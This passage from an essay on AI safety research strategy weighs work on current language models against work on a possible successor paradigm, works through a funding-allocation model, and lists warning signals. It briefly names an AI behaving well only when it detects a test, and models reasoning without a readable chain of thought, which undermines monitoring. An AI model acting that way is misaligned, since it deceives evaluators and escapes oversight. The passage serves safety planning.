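Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree more about whether the old tools would be enough than about whether researchers could apply them. RLHF began with games and robots, which supports Greenblatt's view that methods can carry over to new systems. It doesn't answer Byrnes's concern about motives, because language models already had human habits when developers applied RLHF to them. Much of today's safety work would probably still apply to a successor that starts from a pretrained language model, but far less would apply to one that learns from rewards alone.

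### Strategies and their weaknesses

Two of the people FAR AI interviewed recommended concentrating on language models even if AGI was more likely to come from another method, because researchers can experiment on existing models but not on an unknown design. The write-up compares this to watching out for an oncoming truck even though heart disease is more likely to kill you. This strategy has a weakness, because people tend to assume that the leading method will last. Daniel Filan told FAR AI that many people had once expected AGI to look like the Go program AlphaGo, and he guessed that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

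Other researchers prefer questions that apply to any learning system, such as how to tell whether it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Questions have outlasted specific results in earlier shifts, so this work is less likely to become obsolete. But good questions don't always lead to usable tools, and MIRI's theorems, for example, have been little used. Researchers also disagree about whether solving small problems leads to progress on safety as a whole. Some think that safety has a hard central problem, and that work which avoids it will become obsolete if the paradigm changes. Others reply that most useful work in any field is on small problems, and that many people failed to notice when deep learning had solved its central problem.

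Byrnes wants people to study a likely successor before it looks important. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that brain-like AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years, with at most about 30 person-years of further research. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. If he is right, researchers who wait for impressive results will start too late. They can study brains now, and the programme summarised in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) focuses on reward design, continual learning and planning with a learned model of the world. Work on reward design could be useful even without a new paradigm, if language models come to depend more on reinforcement learning.

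One argument against this strategy is that people have a poor record of choosing successors, especially when they look to the brain. CIFAR's founders, Kurzweil and many of the experts polled in 2012 all expected more from brain science than it delivered. Research on a successor's safety might also help someone build it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profits at stake, though he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases.

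Byrnes also expects that people will discover the next paradigm and that language models will remain research aids comparable to Google or a programmer's editor. OpenAI's AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which suggests that language models can already do more than that, though proving a conjecture is not the same as inventing a new kind of AI.

Funders can depend less on predicting future designs if they hold some money back and pay researchers to pursue a question instead of a particular kind of model. However, people take longer to become experts than funders take to move money, and Bao and colleagues found that previously successful scientists adapted to deep learning more slowly. Money held in reserve also can't go to current problems.

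A reserve is of little use unless someone watches for early signs of a new method. A few technically able people could do this cheaply, but they would see false alarms and miss results that companies keep private. For example, OpenAI's staff knew about the work behind o1 roughly ten months before the public did. Under Byrnes's forecast, there might be no public product to notice before superintelligence, so watching works best if progress is slower than he predicts.

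### Dividing a budget

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between safety research on today's models and on one candidate successor. Assume that work on the successor is useless if no shift happens, and that any shift that does happen is to this candidate. Let the value of research be the square root of the useful spending in millions of dollars, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

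If the chance of a shift is p, the share of current work that transfers is s, and the funder spends x million on today's models, the expected value is:

V = (1 − p) × √x + p × √(s × x + 100 − x)

With p at 50% and s at 25%, the best choice is to spend about $76 million on today's models and $24 million on the successor. Without a shift, the value is √76 = 8.7. With a shift, a quarter of the $76 million is still useful, so the useful total is $43 million and the value is √43 = 6.6. The average is 7.64, compared with 7.50 for spending everything on today's models and 5.00 for spending everything on the successor.

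This table shows the best amount to spend on the successor, in millions of dollars:

| Chance of a shift | Nothing transfers | 25% transfers | 50% transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 24 | 0 |
| 75% | 90 | 83 | 64 |

Based on Alexander's estimate for language models, the 25% row suits a funder who looks three years ahead, and the 50% row suits one who looks nine years ahead. Two funders could therefore divide their money very differently even if they agree about the technology.

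The assumption that the funder picks the right successor matters even more. If the chance of that is only 50%, the best amount in the middle of the table falls from $24 million to nothing, and the 83 in the bottom row falls to 14. This is a strong argument against putting a large share of the money into one candidate, but a weaker one against funding a few small projects on different candidates, which the example leaves out.

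A reserve can do better than either choice with enough warning. Suppose the funder spends $60 million on today's models and holds back $40 million until it is clear which method is winning. With p at 50% and s at 25%, the expected value is 8.7 if late spending works as well as early spending. If the shift comes too fast for the reserve to help, the expected value falls to 6.9, which is lower than if the funder had spent everything on today's models at the start.

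### Signals to watch

No single signal has been reliable, so the early ones should trigger small and reversible steps. A funder or research group could agree on responses like these in advance:

- **A new method keeps improving as its developers add computing power.** Pay a small team to reproduce the result and run existing safety tests on it.
- **An independent group reproduces the result, and the method works on a second kind of task with little redesign.** Release part of the reserve and repeat the most important safety experiments on the new system.
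- **A leading laboratory moves senior staff or a large share of its computing power to the method.** Release most of the reserve and ask the laboratory for access before launch.
- **Models solve longer problems without writing out their working.** Stop counting a readable chain of thought as a main safeguard and pay for checks that don't need one.
- **A company releases a model that keeps learning from its users.** Replace the single round of tests before launch with tests that continue for as long as the model is in use.
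- **A start-up with no published results raises a billion dollars.** Read its papers when they appear, but leave the budget alone.
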